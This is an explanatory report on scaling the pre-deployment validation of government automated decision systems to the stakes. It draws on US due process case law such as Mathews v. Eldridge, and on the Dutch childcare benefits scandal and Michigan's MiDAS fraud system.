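# How much testing automated decisions need before deployment: scaling validation to the stakes

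## Background: automated decisions, validation and the due process test

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or materially shapes a decision an official makes. Governments use these systems to decide who gets benefits, flag claims that look fraudulent and calculate what people must repay. US federal agencies reported about 1,700 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, more than double the previous year's number, and labeled more than a tenth of those uses as affecting people's rights or safety (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026, *The Law of Evaluation*). That count leaves out the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food assistance. It probably also misses a lot of ordinary software that decides cases but that nobody calls AI.

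An agency that wants to use such software on people's cases must first decide how much to test it. It could deploy the system at once (deployment being the point from which the outputs affect real people's cases) and rely on appeals to catch the mistakes. Or it could spend a year testing the system on old cases whose right answers it already knows, while claimants remain stuck with the slow process the software would replace. Too little testing can do serious harm. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Michigan's labor department deployed a fraud detection system that accused nearly 40,000 applicants, with an error rate of 93 percent. But a chatbot that gives out office opening hours needs far less testing than a program that cuts off someone's income. US courts already scale procedure to the stakes using the three-factor balancing test that Justice Lewis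 Powell set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), though they developed it for hearings, not software.

### The kinds of system

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. A programmer writes the conditions of a statute into code, such as an income limit or a minimum number of weeks worked, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Data matching compares records from different sources, such as a benefit claim and an employer's wage report, and flags cases where they disagree. A risk score comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases. It estimates, for example, how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, and the agency chooses the score above which it will act. Language models, the newest kind, take in and produce ordinary text, so agencies use them to answer claimants' questions or to help staff work through a file.

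Agencies often combine these. Ho and colleagues describe three waves of AI tools in US state benefits programs: fraud detection, then chatbots, then help with deciding claims. The later tools can go wrong in ways that a fixed rule cannot. New York City's chatbot, for example, wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. By March 2026, Magesh, Martin and colleagues had published a randomized trial of generative AI in benefits adjudication, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. They concluded that evaluators have to study such tools in the setting where staff will use them. The variety of tools is one reason to doubt that a single set of safeguards could fit every system. *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, by Martin, Surani and colleagues, makes this argument against rules that attach the same protections to any use of AI, and bases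 its alternative on due process law.

### Validation and its neighbors

Validation means gathering evidence that a system gives correct and lawful results for the people and use the agency has in mind. This definition is close to the one in the international quality standard ISO 9000, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines validation as confirmation through "objective evidence" that a product meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application".

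Verification, unlike validation, checks whether a system does what its specification says. Suppose a statute counts wages in the week when a person earns them, but the specification mistakenly counts them in the week when the employer pays. A system that implemented the specification without a single bug would pass verification and still decide cases wrongly. The agency would find out only by comparing the system's outputs with legally correct decisions. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) states that nobody can validate a system without knowing its use, its context and the needs of the organization using it. So a vendor can verify its product alone but needs the agency's help to validate it, and good results in one state's program don't automatically carry over to another's.

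In the same NIST outline, testing is narrower than validation. It means measuring a defined characteristic by a procedure that others could repeat. Testing is one of many methods, which also include interviews with users. But most of the evidence that matters for decisions about people comes from tests, and in everyday speech "testing" often refers to the whole process.

A high score on a public benchmark doesn't amount to validation either. Ho and colleagues point out in *The Law of Evaluation* that benchmarks, which measure a model against standard datasets, miss how people use the system and how its data change over time. NIST wants developers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the conditions of expected use. Its draft framework from August 2026 goes further and gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all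 tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

"Audit" is the least clearly defined of the related terms. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and that lawmakers may use it to mean an agency's self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. DataKind UK's *Understanding the impact of algorithms* uses the word only for an examination by someone outside the organization that deploys the system. This definition is more useful because it specifies who does the checking. An auditor may repeat the agency's validation or examine something else, such as bias against a particular group or compliance with a regulation.

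The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes audits from impact assessments. In US federal practice, an impact assessment is a document in which an agency states a system's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and whether the data are good enough. The White House budget office has required these documents and, separately, testing under realistic conditions before deployment. The distinction matters because an official could complete much of an impact assessment without running the system on a single case. The document records what the agency believes about the error rate, which may not be based on measurement.

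Monitoring means measuring a system's errors after deployment. It includes what NIST calls functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Agencies need monitoring even after careful validation, because evaluation results go out of date as the population, the law and sometimes the system itself change. But monitoring finds errors that people have already suffered, so it can't replace validation. The methods are also immature. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review, records repeated calls for guidance on how to do it.

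### Procedural due process

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The Fifth Amendment applies this rule to the federal government, and the Fourteenth applies it to the states. Procedural due process concerns how officials reach a decision, so a claimant who wins on this ground gets a fairer procedure but may still be denied the benefit. It mainly requires officials to tell people the case against them and give them a chance to answer it "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner".

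A lawyer bringing such a claim must first show that the government is taking liberty or property. By 1970, the Supreme Court regarded benefits as an entitlement of anyone who meets the statutory conditions, rather than a gift the state can withdraw as it pleases. In both cases below, the government accepted that due process applied and that people could eventually have a full hearing. The parties disagreed about what had to happen before the payments stopped.

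### Goldberg v. Kelly

Twenty New York City residents brought the lawsuits that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) after officials stopped their public assistance or were about to. Fourteen were on a federally supported program for families with children, and six were on Home Relief, the state's general assistance program. Officials stopped Juan DeJesus's Home Relief because he refused counseling for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. When the residents sued, New York did not require officials to provide notice or a hearing before cutting off aid.

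The state and city then adopted a procedure, which the plaintiffs also challenged. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility had to discuss them with the recipient. If the caseworker and a supervisor still thought the person ineligible, the supervisor sent a letter giving the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to request a review by a higher official and could submit a written statement, but had no right to appear in person. If the official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a "fair hearing", with oral evidence and cross-examination, only after payments stopped, and could recover the missed payments by winning. State rules required that hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that officials did not keep to these limits.

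The Court held that New York had to hold an evidentiary hearing before it stopped the payments. The state had to give recipients timely notice with detailed reasons and let them speak to the decision maker in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though it did not have to supply one. The decision maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to give reasons based on the evidence from the hearing. This hearing did not have to be a trial, and a complete record and full written opinion could wait for the later hearing.

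Justice William Brennan's reasoning depended on what happens to a welfare recipient during a dispute over benefits. Cutting off aid before the dispute is resolved may take from an eligible person "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone looking for food is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. Brennan also thought written review was a bad way to establish the facts, because most recipients could not write effectively and many terminations depended on whether somebody was telling the truth. He granted that hearings would cost the state money and that it would probably never recover payments to ineligible people, but he thought prompt hearings and better use of staff could limit the expense.

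Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, expected the ruling to hurt other poor people. He argued that if the government could not easily take anyone off the rolls, it would investigate exhaustively before adding anyone, and many applicants would stay destitute while they waited. He also complained that nothing in this kind of balancing "indicates what tomorrow's balance will be".

### Mathews v. Eldridge

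Six years after *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court weighed the interests again and ruled against the recipient. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that he was no better. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively found that he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge answered that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency made its finding final, and his benefits stopped after July. He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a hearing before an administrative law judge. Instead he sued, relying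 on *Goldberg*, and won in two lower courts.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Powell, writing for the majority, drew from the earlier cases three factors that a court must consider:

1. the private interest that the government's decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will lead to an "erroneous deprivation" of that interest, together with the "probable value" of adding safeguards or using different ones;
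3. "the Government's interest", which includes "the function involved" and the "fiscal and administrative burdens" of the extra procedure.

An erroneous deprivation is the taking of something to which a person has a legal right. The private interest, the first factor, is what the person stands to lose from a wrong decision. Powell thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, a worker who won in the end would get full back pay, and other public aid might fill the gap. He acknowledged that more than a year could pass between the cutoff and a decision after a hearing. A footnote to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, cites 1965 figures that put the median liquid assets of a disabled worker's family at $940. Brennan, now in dissent, called the majority's view of the hardship speculative. He pointed to the record, which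 showed that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge home and that the family's furniture had been repossessed, leaving Eldridge, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed.

The second factor probably explains more of the difference between the two cases. An official who ends disability benefits relies mostly on X-rays, laboratory results and reports by doctors who have examined the worker, and can assess that evidence well on paper. Eldridge had seen the agency's reasons and could answer them in writing, and a representative could have read his whole file. A hearing would therefore correct fewer mistakes than in welfare cases. Powell accepted that credibility might matter in some disability cases, but wrote that the rules must fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

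One party cited a reversal rate of 58.6 percent among appealed reconsideration decisions, and the other cited an overall rate of 3.3 percent. Powell treated the figures as relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not show that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. This criticism of the statistics was reasonable, but it left the Court to decide the case without a measured error rate for the process it was upholding.

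Powell expected nearly everyone facing termination to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until the hearing ended. He did not estimate the cost, saying only that it "would not be insubstantial". He also raised a concern close to Black's, that the money spent protecting people who are probably ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". The Court concluded that the existing paper procedure was enough before the cutoff, with the full hearing to follow.

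### The balance as an inequality

Powell wrote that at some point the cost of an additional safeguard may outweigh its benefit. His factors then fit into one line. Let p₀ be the probability of an erroneous deprivation under the existing procedure, p₁ the probability with the safeguard added, L the loss that a wrong decision causes and C the cost of the safeguard per case. The government owes the safeguard when

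(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

The government owes a safeguard when the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by what the person would lose, exceeds the safeguard's cost. Invented figures show how *Goldberg* and *Mathews* can both follow from this rule. Suppose a hearing costs $150 per case, including the benefits paid in the meantime, and cuts wrongful terminations from 5 in 100 to 3 in 100. If a wrongful termination does $20,000 of harm because the family loses its home, the hearing prevents $400 of expected loss per case, and the government owes it. If the harm is only $5,000, the hearing prevents $100, and the government doesn't owe it. If the evidence is mostly medical records, so that a hearing would correct just 1 case in 1,000, it prevents only $20 of expected loss even when the harm is $20,000, and the government again doesn't owe it.

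The inequality simplifies the law. No judge in either case put a number on any of its terms, and Powell said that financial cost alone does not control the answer. He said the benefit includes society's assurance that official action is just, and he gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of the administrators who had designed the procedure. Neither consideration has an obvious place in the formula. The formula also uses averages over a whole class of cases, so a person whose circumstances are much worse than usual, as Eldridge's seem to have been, gets a procedure chosen for the typical case.

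Judges made this test to decide who gets a hearing and when, so using it to decide how much validation a system needs extends it. The safeguard becomes a validation study that the agency carries out before deployment, and p₀ − p₁ becomes the fall in the error rate when the agency fixes the problems the study finds or drops the system. The test partly suits this use because a validation study measures error across the generality of cases, which is where Powell told courts to look. It fits less well in other ways. A hearing protects a particular person who asks for it, whereas validation protects people who have no case yet and may never learn that a study took place. The costs also differ, because an agency pays for most of a study once but has to pay for each new hearing.

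Legal scholars began adapting due process to software well before the current systems existed. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, proposed reworking notice, hearings and rulemaking for automated government. Ho and colleagues now argue that due process requires evaluation of the system itself. Whether that is good constitutional law depends in part on the size of each term in the due process balance, and is discussed later.

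## The private interest: what a wrong decision costs a person

In the inequality above, L stands for all the harm that a wrong decision does to a person. This includes lost money, but Powell also considered need and delay in *Mathews*. Fraud detection software puts even more at risk, because a false accusation can leave someone with a debt, a fine and a record of dishonesty.

### The parts of the stakes

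An agency can rate the stakes of a wrong decision on six factors: how much a person loses, how much they need what they lost, how long the loss lasts before correction, whether anyone can undo it, what penalties and stigma come with it, and how many people it affects.

The amount of money lost is the easiest part of the harm to measure, but it means little unless the agency also knows how much the household needs the money. Losing $400 a month may annoy a household with savings but force another out of its home. The agency could express the loss as a share of what the household has to live on. Agencies that run means-tested programs already hold most of the figures for this.

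Harm can grow faster the longer a wrong decision stands. A family can often get through two weeks without a benefit by borrowing, but by the third month it may be facing eviction. The agency should base its rating on how long people actually wait, since officials sometimes miss legal deadlines, as New York's did in *Goldberg*. Back pay also can't return a home that a lender has already sold.

Penalties can make the loss several times larger than the disputed benefit. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that Michigan demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, from people its software accused of fraud. The state seized tax refunds and garnished wages, and people reported that the fraud finding showed up in background checks and made it hard to find work. So a false fraud finding over $3,000 in benefits might cost a person $12,000 and make it harder to get a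 job, while a wrongly denied claim for the same amount would withhold $3,000.

The number of people affected isn't part of anyone's private interest, but it changes what a test is worth, because the cost of a study, unlike that of hearings, hardly depends on the number of claimants. If the study costs F and the system will decide N cases, the study is worth its cost when

N × (p₀ − p₁) × L > F

An agency should set the level of testing by the worst rating rather than the average, at least for the ratings that concern one person. Averaging would give a middling score to a decision that takes little money but leads to the loss of a home. Using the worst rating avoids this, but it means testing some systems more than they need.

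### Many small losses and a few ruinous ones

Suppose two systems each mistakenly take €10 million a year from people who owe nothing. The first takes €20 from each of 500,000 people, and the second takes €20,000 from each of 500 people. Everyone affected has €25,000 to live on for the year. If only the total matters, the two systems need the same amount of testing.

Most people would probably want more testing for the second system. Economists usually explain part of that preference by saying that a euro matters more to someone who has fewer of them. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of a person's resources. For someone with €25,000, a €20 loss then reduces welfare by ln(25,000 ÷ 24,980), or about 0.0008 units, and a €20,000 loss reduces it by ln(25,000 ÷ 5,000), or about 1.61. The total loss is about 400 units for the first system and 805 for the second, so the second does about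 twice the harm. But this method still adds up losses across people. It treats one ruined household as equal to about 2,000 people who lose €20 each, and it would rank the first system as worse if that system overcharged slightly more than a million people.

Some moral philosophers reject that kind of sum and hold that no number of trivial losses can outweigh a ruinous one. Applied strictly, their view has odd results too. If a system wrongly took €20 from each of ten million people, they would lose €200 million in total, yet the agency would have to ignore it as long as some other system had a single ruinous error left to fix. The agency would also have to draw a line between trivial and ruinous losses, and two people with losses just €10 apart, on either side of that line, would get very different protection.

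For large systems the disagreement often doesn't matter. A €200,000 study that halved the errors would save €5 million in either of the two systems, so it is justified on both views. The views differ for small programs. Suppose a county wants software to decide 200 cases a year, a wrong decision costs €20,000, and a €200,000 study would cut the error rate from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100. In a year the study would prevent two wrong decisions, worth €40,000. That is less than the study costs, so judged by total cost alone, the county should deploy the system without it.

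This is hard to justify to the two families, who would face an untested risk of ruin because few other people share it. In *Goldberg*, nobody's right to a hearing depended on how many others were in the same position. The county has alternatives, such as keeping its caseworkers or sharing the cost of a study with other counties. So the most defensible rule is probably to base the minimum evidence on the worst plausible loss to one person, and any further spending on the number of people affected.

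### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents a day care allowance, which covers up to 90 percent of the cost for low-income households. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks afterwards, so a parent who fails a check owes money back.

In 2013 the tax authority adopted a risk model to find fraud in these claims. The model scored claims automatically, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Gilman writes that the algorithm associated fraud with low income and ethnic minorities, that it used dual nationality as a data point, and that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely to come under suspicion. This ratio describes who was selected, but it doesn't show what share of the selected parents were innocent or separate the model's effect from the choices of the staff who used it.

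Staff also selected parents without using the model. An anti-fraud team known as CAF investigated childcare agencies, and officials then treated an agency's customers collectively as suspects. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report on redress, counts 31 rulings by the Dutch human rights institute on individual complaints of discrimination. The institute found indirect discrimination on grounds of race in 27, direct discrimination in one and no discrimination in three. People who complain aren't a random sample of those affected, so these figures don't show how common discrimination was.

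Accused parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out why officials suspected them or which evidence was missing. The tax authority demanded thousands of euros from many of them, and tens of thousands from some who had claimed for several years. It also labeled some people as acting with "intent or gross negligence", which could disqualify them from a personal payment plan and make the whole debt due at once. The ministry has compensated about 4,800 people for wrongful use of that label in other allowances, such as those for rent and health insurance.

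Gilman lists deeper poverty, mental distress and suicides among the consequences, and reports that the authorities placed more than 1,600 children of affected families in foster care. The figure doesn't show how many of those removals the false accusations caused, but it does show how far the consequences may extend beyond the decision that the software supports. Rating the model's stakes by the size of an average allowance would have missed the risk that children could be taken from their families.

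The number of affected families is still in dispute. Gilman puts the number of accused parents at up to 30,000. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress, and the Ministerie van Financiën had recognized 43,753 of them as victims. But seven people close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received that status, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister, State Secretary Sandra Palmen, called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She refused to repeat the assessments, although she considers that the only way to find out. The government will not ask for any of the compensation back.

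A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. A full parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy followed in 2024. Gilman quotes one parliamentary investigation on officials' "assumption that eighty percent of the recipients were fraudsters". Staff who believe that are unlikely to notice when a model flags innocent people.

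### What the model did and what the law did

Much of the financial damage came from a rule about repayment. For years the tax authority interpreted the childcare law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the day care bill had no right to any allowance for that year. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

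Suppose a year of day care costs €12,000. The allowance covers €10,800 and the parent owes €1,200, but she can prove she paid only €900. Under the strict reading, she must repay all €10,800. Under a proportional reading, she is entitled to 90 percent of the €11,700 in proven payments, or €10,530, so she repays €270, one-fortieth as much.

No accuracy test would have prevented this harm. A validation study checks whether a model reaches the legally correct decision, and before October 2019 that decision was to take back the full €10,800. A perfect model would have found this parent every time, and it would have increased the damage by finding more parents with small gaps in their records. In Michigan, by contrast, a test on old cases could have exposed the problem before deployment, because the overwhelming majority of the accusations that auditors reviewed there were false.

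The *Mathews* balance misses the harm for a similar reason. It counts erroneous deprivations, and under the strict reading this parent had no right to the money, so taking it back doesn't count as an error. To notice the problem, an agency has to ask what a *correct* flag does to a person, as well as how often flags are correct. If a correct flag leads to a €10,800 bill for a €300 gap, somebody has to change the rule, and until then the agency has a good reason not to automate the search for people who break it.

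The harsh law doesn't excuse the model, though. The law raised the loss for everyone the tax authority pursued, and biased selection affected who those people were, so each made the effects of the other worse. It is probably impossible now to say how much of the total harm the model caused. The Ministerie van Financiën lists five criteria that assessors use to decide whether officials treated a parent with individual bias: stopping the allowance without an individual assessment, asking for too many documents, running a zero-tolerance investigation, failing to ask for missing information, and refusing or cutting the allowance over the slightest irregularity. The last comes close to the all-or-nothing rule, the others describe how officials handled a case, and none concerns whether the risk model selected the parent.

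### Redress in 2026

The Dutch compensation formula is an attempt to put a price on several of the six parts. A victim receives 25 percent of the disputed amount for material damage, and €500 for each half-year of trouble for the rest. A parent wrongly pursued for €20,000 over six years would get €5,000 for the first and €6,000 for the second. The period runs from the first bad news until the decision on compensation, so it includes the time parents spend waiting for redress. Every victim gets at least €30,000 in total.

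By the end of 2025 the average award was about €40,400. About 60 percent of victims had received no more than the €30,000 minimum, while 1,864 had received over €90,000. These awards are weak evidence for estimating L for a similar system, because the government chose the minimum and did not calculate it from anyone's losses. The awards also leave out many losses. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had claimed for further damage, which can include medical costs, lost income or the loss of a home.

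The scheme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. Just over €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation. The total budget of €11.3 billion is about €258,000 per recognized parent, though it also pays for debt relief, payments to children and former partners, and almost 1,900 staff. In October NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* put the budget closer to €12 billion.

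Each victim has waited longer because there are so many victims. Courts ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. It rejected 14,805 parents at the first check and later recognized them after a fuller one. The government wants to offer every parent a financial settlement by the end of 2027. But the foundation that handles most of the further claims was closing about 300 a month in September and needs to close at least 675 a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By mid-October the government was expected to miss its target, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

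Money cannot make up for some of the losses. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that victims learned in September 2026 that the government would not, for now, carry out a promised review of every case in which the authorities had removed a child. One couple's daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. In November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to a victim's children. Three members of parliament raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

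### Santosky v. Kramer and the standard of proof

In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a US court demanded stronger evidence because the loss was so severe. A New York county had taken three children from John and Annie Santosky, the first after injuries that included a broken femur and the youngest three days after his birth. About four years later, the county asked a state court to end their parental rights permanently. State law allowed this on a "fair preponderance of the evidence", meaning the judge had to find permanent neglect more likely than not.

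The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Constitution required a stricter standard of proof. Justice Harry Blackmun applied the *Mathews* test. He found the private interest exceptionally strong because the state wanted to end the parents' right rather than limit it, and nobody could reverse the decision. He also found that an even standard of proof divided the risk of error unfairly between the parents and the state, and that a stricter one would hardly hinder the state. The ruling required states to have at least "clear and convincing evidence" before ending parents' rights.

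A little algebra shows why the required evidence should rise with the stakes. Let P be the probability that the parents are neglectful, W the harm of wrongly ending their rights and M the harm of wrongly leaving those rights in place. Ending the rights has an expected cost of (1 − P) × W, and leaving them has an expected cost of P × M. The first is smaller when

P > W ÷ (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the preponderance standard. It rises to 75 percent if wrongly ending the rights is three times as bad, and to 90 percent if it is nine times as bad. Courts don't attach official percentages to their standards, but Blackmun also required stronger proof because wrongly ending the rights was the worse mistake. The same reasoning supports asking for more validation when a system's mistakes can ruin people rather than inconvenience them.

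The analogy has limits, because a standard of proof applies to one person's case while validation concerns a system's results across many cases. Suppose a careful study finds that 90 percent of a system's fraud flags are right. An official who treated each flag as clear and convincing proof would wrongly find 100 of every 1,000 flagged people guilty of fraud, including some who could have cleared themselves by showing a pay slip. The study gives the agency grounds to investigate the people flagged, but the agency still has to prove each case. Proof in every case also doesn't show that the system works, because an agency could prove each fraud it alleged while its software sent investigators mainly to immigrant families.

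Raising a standard of proof also trades one kind of mistake for another. Fewer parents wrongly lose their children, but more children stay with parents who neglect them. Validation can reduce both kinds of mistakes, because it may reveal a fault that the agency can repair, such as a badly converted wage record. But a study takes money and time, whereas a stricter standard costs the state little to adopt.

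Justice William Rehnquist objected in his dissent that the majority had judged a single feature of New York's procedure without asking whether the procedure as a whole was fair. An agency could likewise argue that human review and appeals make up for thin testing. Even someone who accepts the majority's reasoning gets little help from it in deciding how much testing is enough. Blackmun could choose from a few standards that judges had used for generations, but validation has no such set of standards, so an agency must decide for itself how low the error rate has to be and how certain it needs to be of that figure.

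## The risk of error: what has to be measured

The due process inequality needs a value for p₀, the existing risk of error. An agency choosing software may instead see a figure for accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right. A system can be very accurate in this sense even when most of the people it accuses are innocent.

Suppose a tool checks 100,000 benefit claims, 2 percent of which are fraudulent. It catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones.

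| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The tool classifies 94,900 claims correctly, so its accuracy is about 95 percent, though a program that never flagged anybody would be 98 percent accurate. But 4,900 of the tool's 6,700 accusations, or 73 percent, are wrong. Honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1, so the small percentage of them who are wrongly accused outnumber the fraudsters the tool catches.

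The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the tool flags, here 4,900 ÷ 98,000, or 5 percent. It is the risk that an honest person runs by filing a claim. The false accusation share is the share of flags that are wrong, here 4,900 ÷ 6,700, or 73 percent. An official who has just received a flag needs this second figure, which means here that the flagged person is probably innocent.

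The false accusation share also depends on how common fraud is. If π is the fraction of claims that are fraudulent, t the fraction of fraud that the tool catches and f the false positive rate, then

false accusation share = f(1 − π) ÷ [f(1 − π) + tπ]

With the same tool, the share of flagged claims that are legitimate falls to 18 percent if 20 percent of all claims are fraudulent and rises to 92 percent if 0.5 percent are. On a test set that is half fraud, it would be only about 5 percent, so a vendor could truthfully report an excellent result that would not hold in a real program. To lower the share to 10 percent when 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent without missing any more fraud.

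Either measure can go into the inequality if the agency multiplies it by the right number of people. Five percent of 98,000 honest claimants and 73 percent of 6,700 accusations both give about 4,900 expected false accusations. If the agency instead took 5 percent of the accusations, it would expect only 335 false ones and badly underestimate what a test is worth.

### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compare records, find people guilty of fraud and collect money from them. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* traces the purchase to the state's financial trouble after the 2008 crisis. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it may have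 missed millions of dollars in overpayments. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that MiDAS cost $47 million and cites a state report that said it was designed to work without human intervention.

*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how MiDAS worked. The system followed fixed sequences of if-then rules, called "logic trees", rather than a statistical model. The agency wrote the logic trees, and a contractor called FAST coded them. When MiDAS found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they used paper mail. If no answer arrived in time, the rules required a finding that the person had deliberately lied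 or concealed information. The questionnaire did not warn people of this.

People who answered could still incriminate themselves by accident. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the state auditor's description of the two questions. The agency asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and why the claimant had felt entitled to them. The logic tree treated it as fraud if the claimant answered "yes" about intent, or answered "no" but ticked one of three particular reasons, such as needing the money.

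After a finding of fraud, MiDAS sent notices that gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid, but not its reasons for thinking the claimant had acted intentionally. If 30 days passed without an appeal, MiDAS sent a demand for the money plus a penalty and interest, and collection began. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, had stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it found her guilty because she had not replied. It billed her $34,475, of which $7,095 was benefits. She conceded that the notices were in her account, but she had stopped reading it because she was no longer claiming benefits.

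The wage data were also faulty. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depended on weekly earnings. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it divided the quarterly total evenly across the weeks, a practice called income spreading. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and truthfully reports no wages for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Income spreading gives her $6,000 ÷ 13, or about $462, for every week, so all seven truthful reports look false. The agency's notice to one claimant in the lawsuit listed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

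Many of the records were also old. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided cases dating back to 2007. CSG, the consulting firm that managed the project, told the agency in September 2014 that such cases were more complicated, partly because they involved converted data.

MiDAS might well have passed verification. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in 2014, testified that "it did what we thought it was to do", according to a later opinion of the same district court. The fault was in the rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that his superiors did not follow his advice against the fraud logic trees. Moffet-Massey switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The supervisors later won in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS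 Institute, Inc*, 2023) because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy, according to Gilman. Carr adds that people lost homes to foreclosure, had vehicles repossessed and were still failing credit checks years later. Bankruptcy often brought no quick relief, because the agency routinely asked courts to let its claims survive as debts from fraud. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), though some of that money came from people who had committed fraud. In January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 of the accused, Bridge Michigan reports.

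### What the 93 percent figure measures

The state's own reviews don't support a 93 percent error rate for the whole system, the figure given by Gilman and Carr and by Ho and colleagues. It comes from a 2016 review of 22,427 of about 53,600 fraud findings. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93.5 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The Associated Press (2017) describes the figure as the error rate in cases that the computer had decided automatically.

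The agency then turned to cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Its final results, published that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover every fraud penalty from the MiDAS period that the accused person had not appealed.

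| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the same overall result. Including appealed cases, the accusations involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case.

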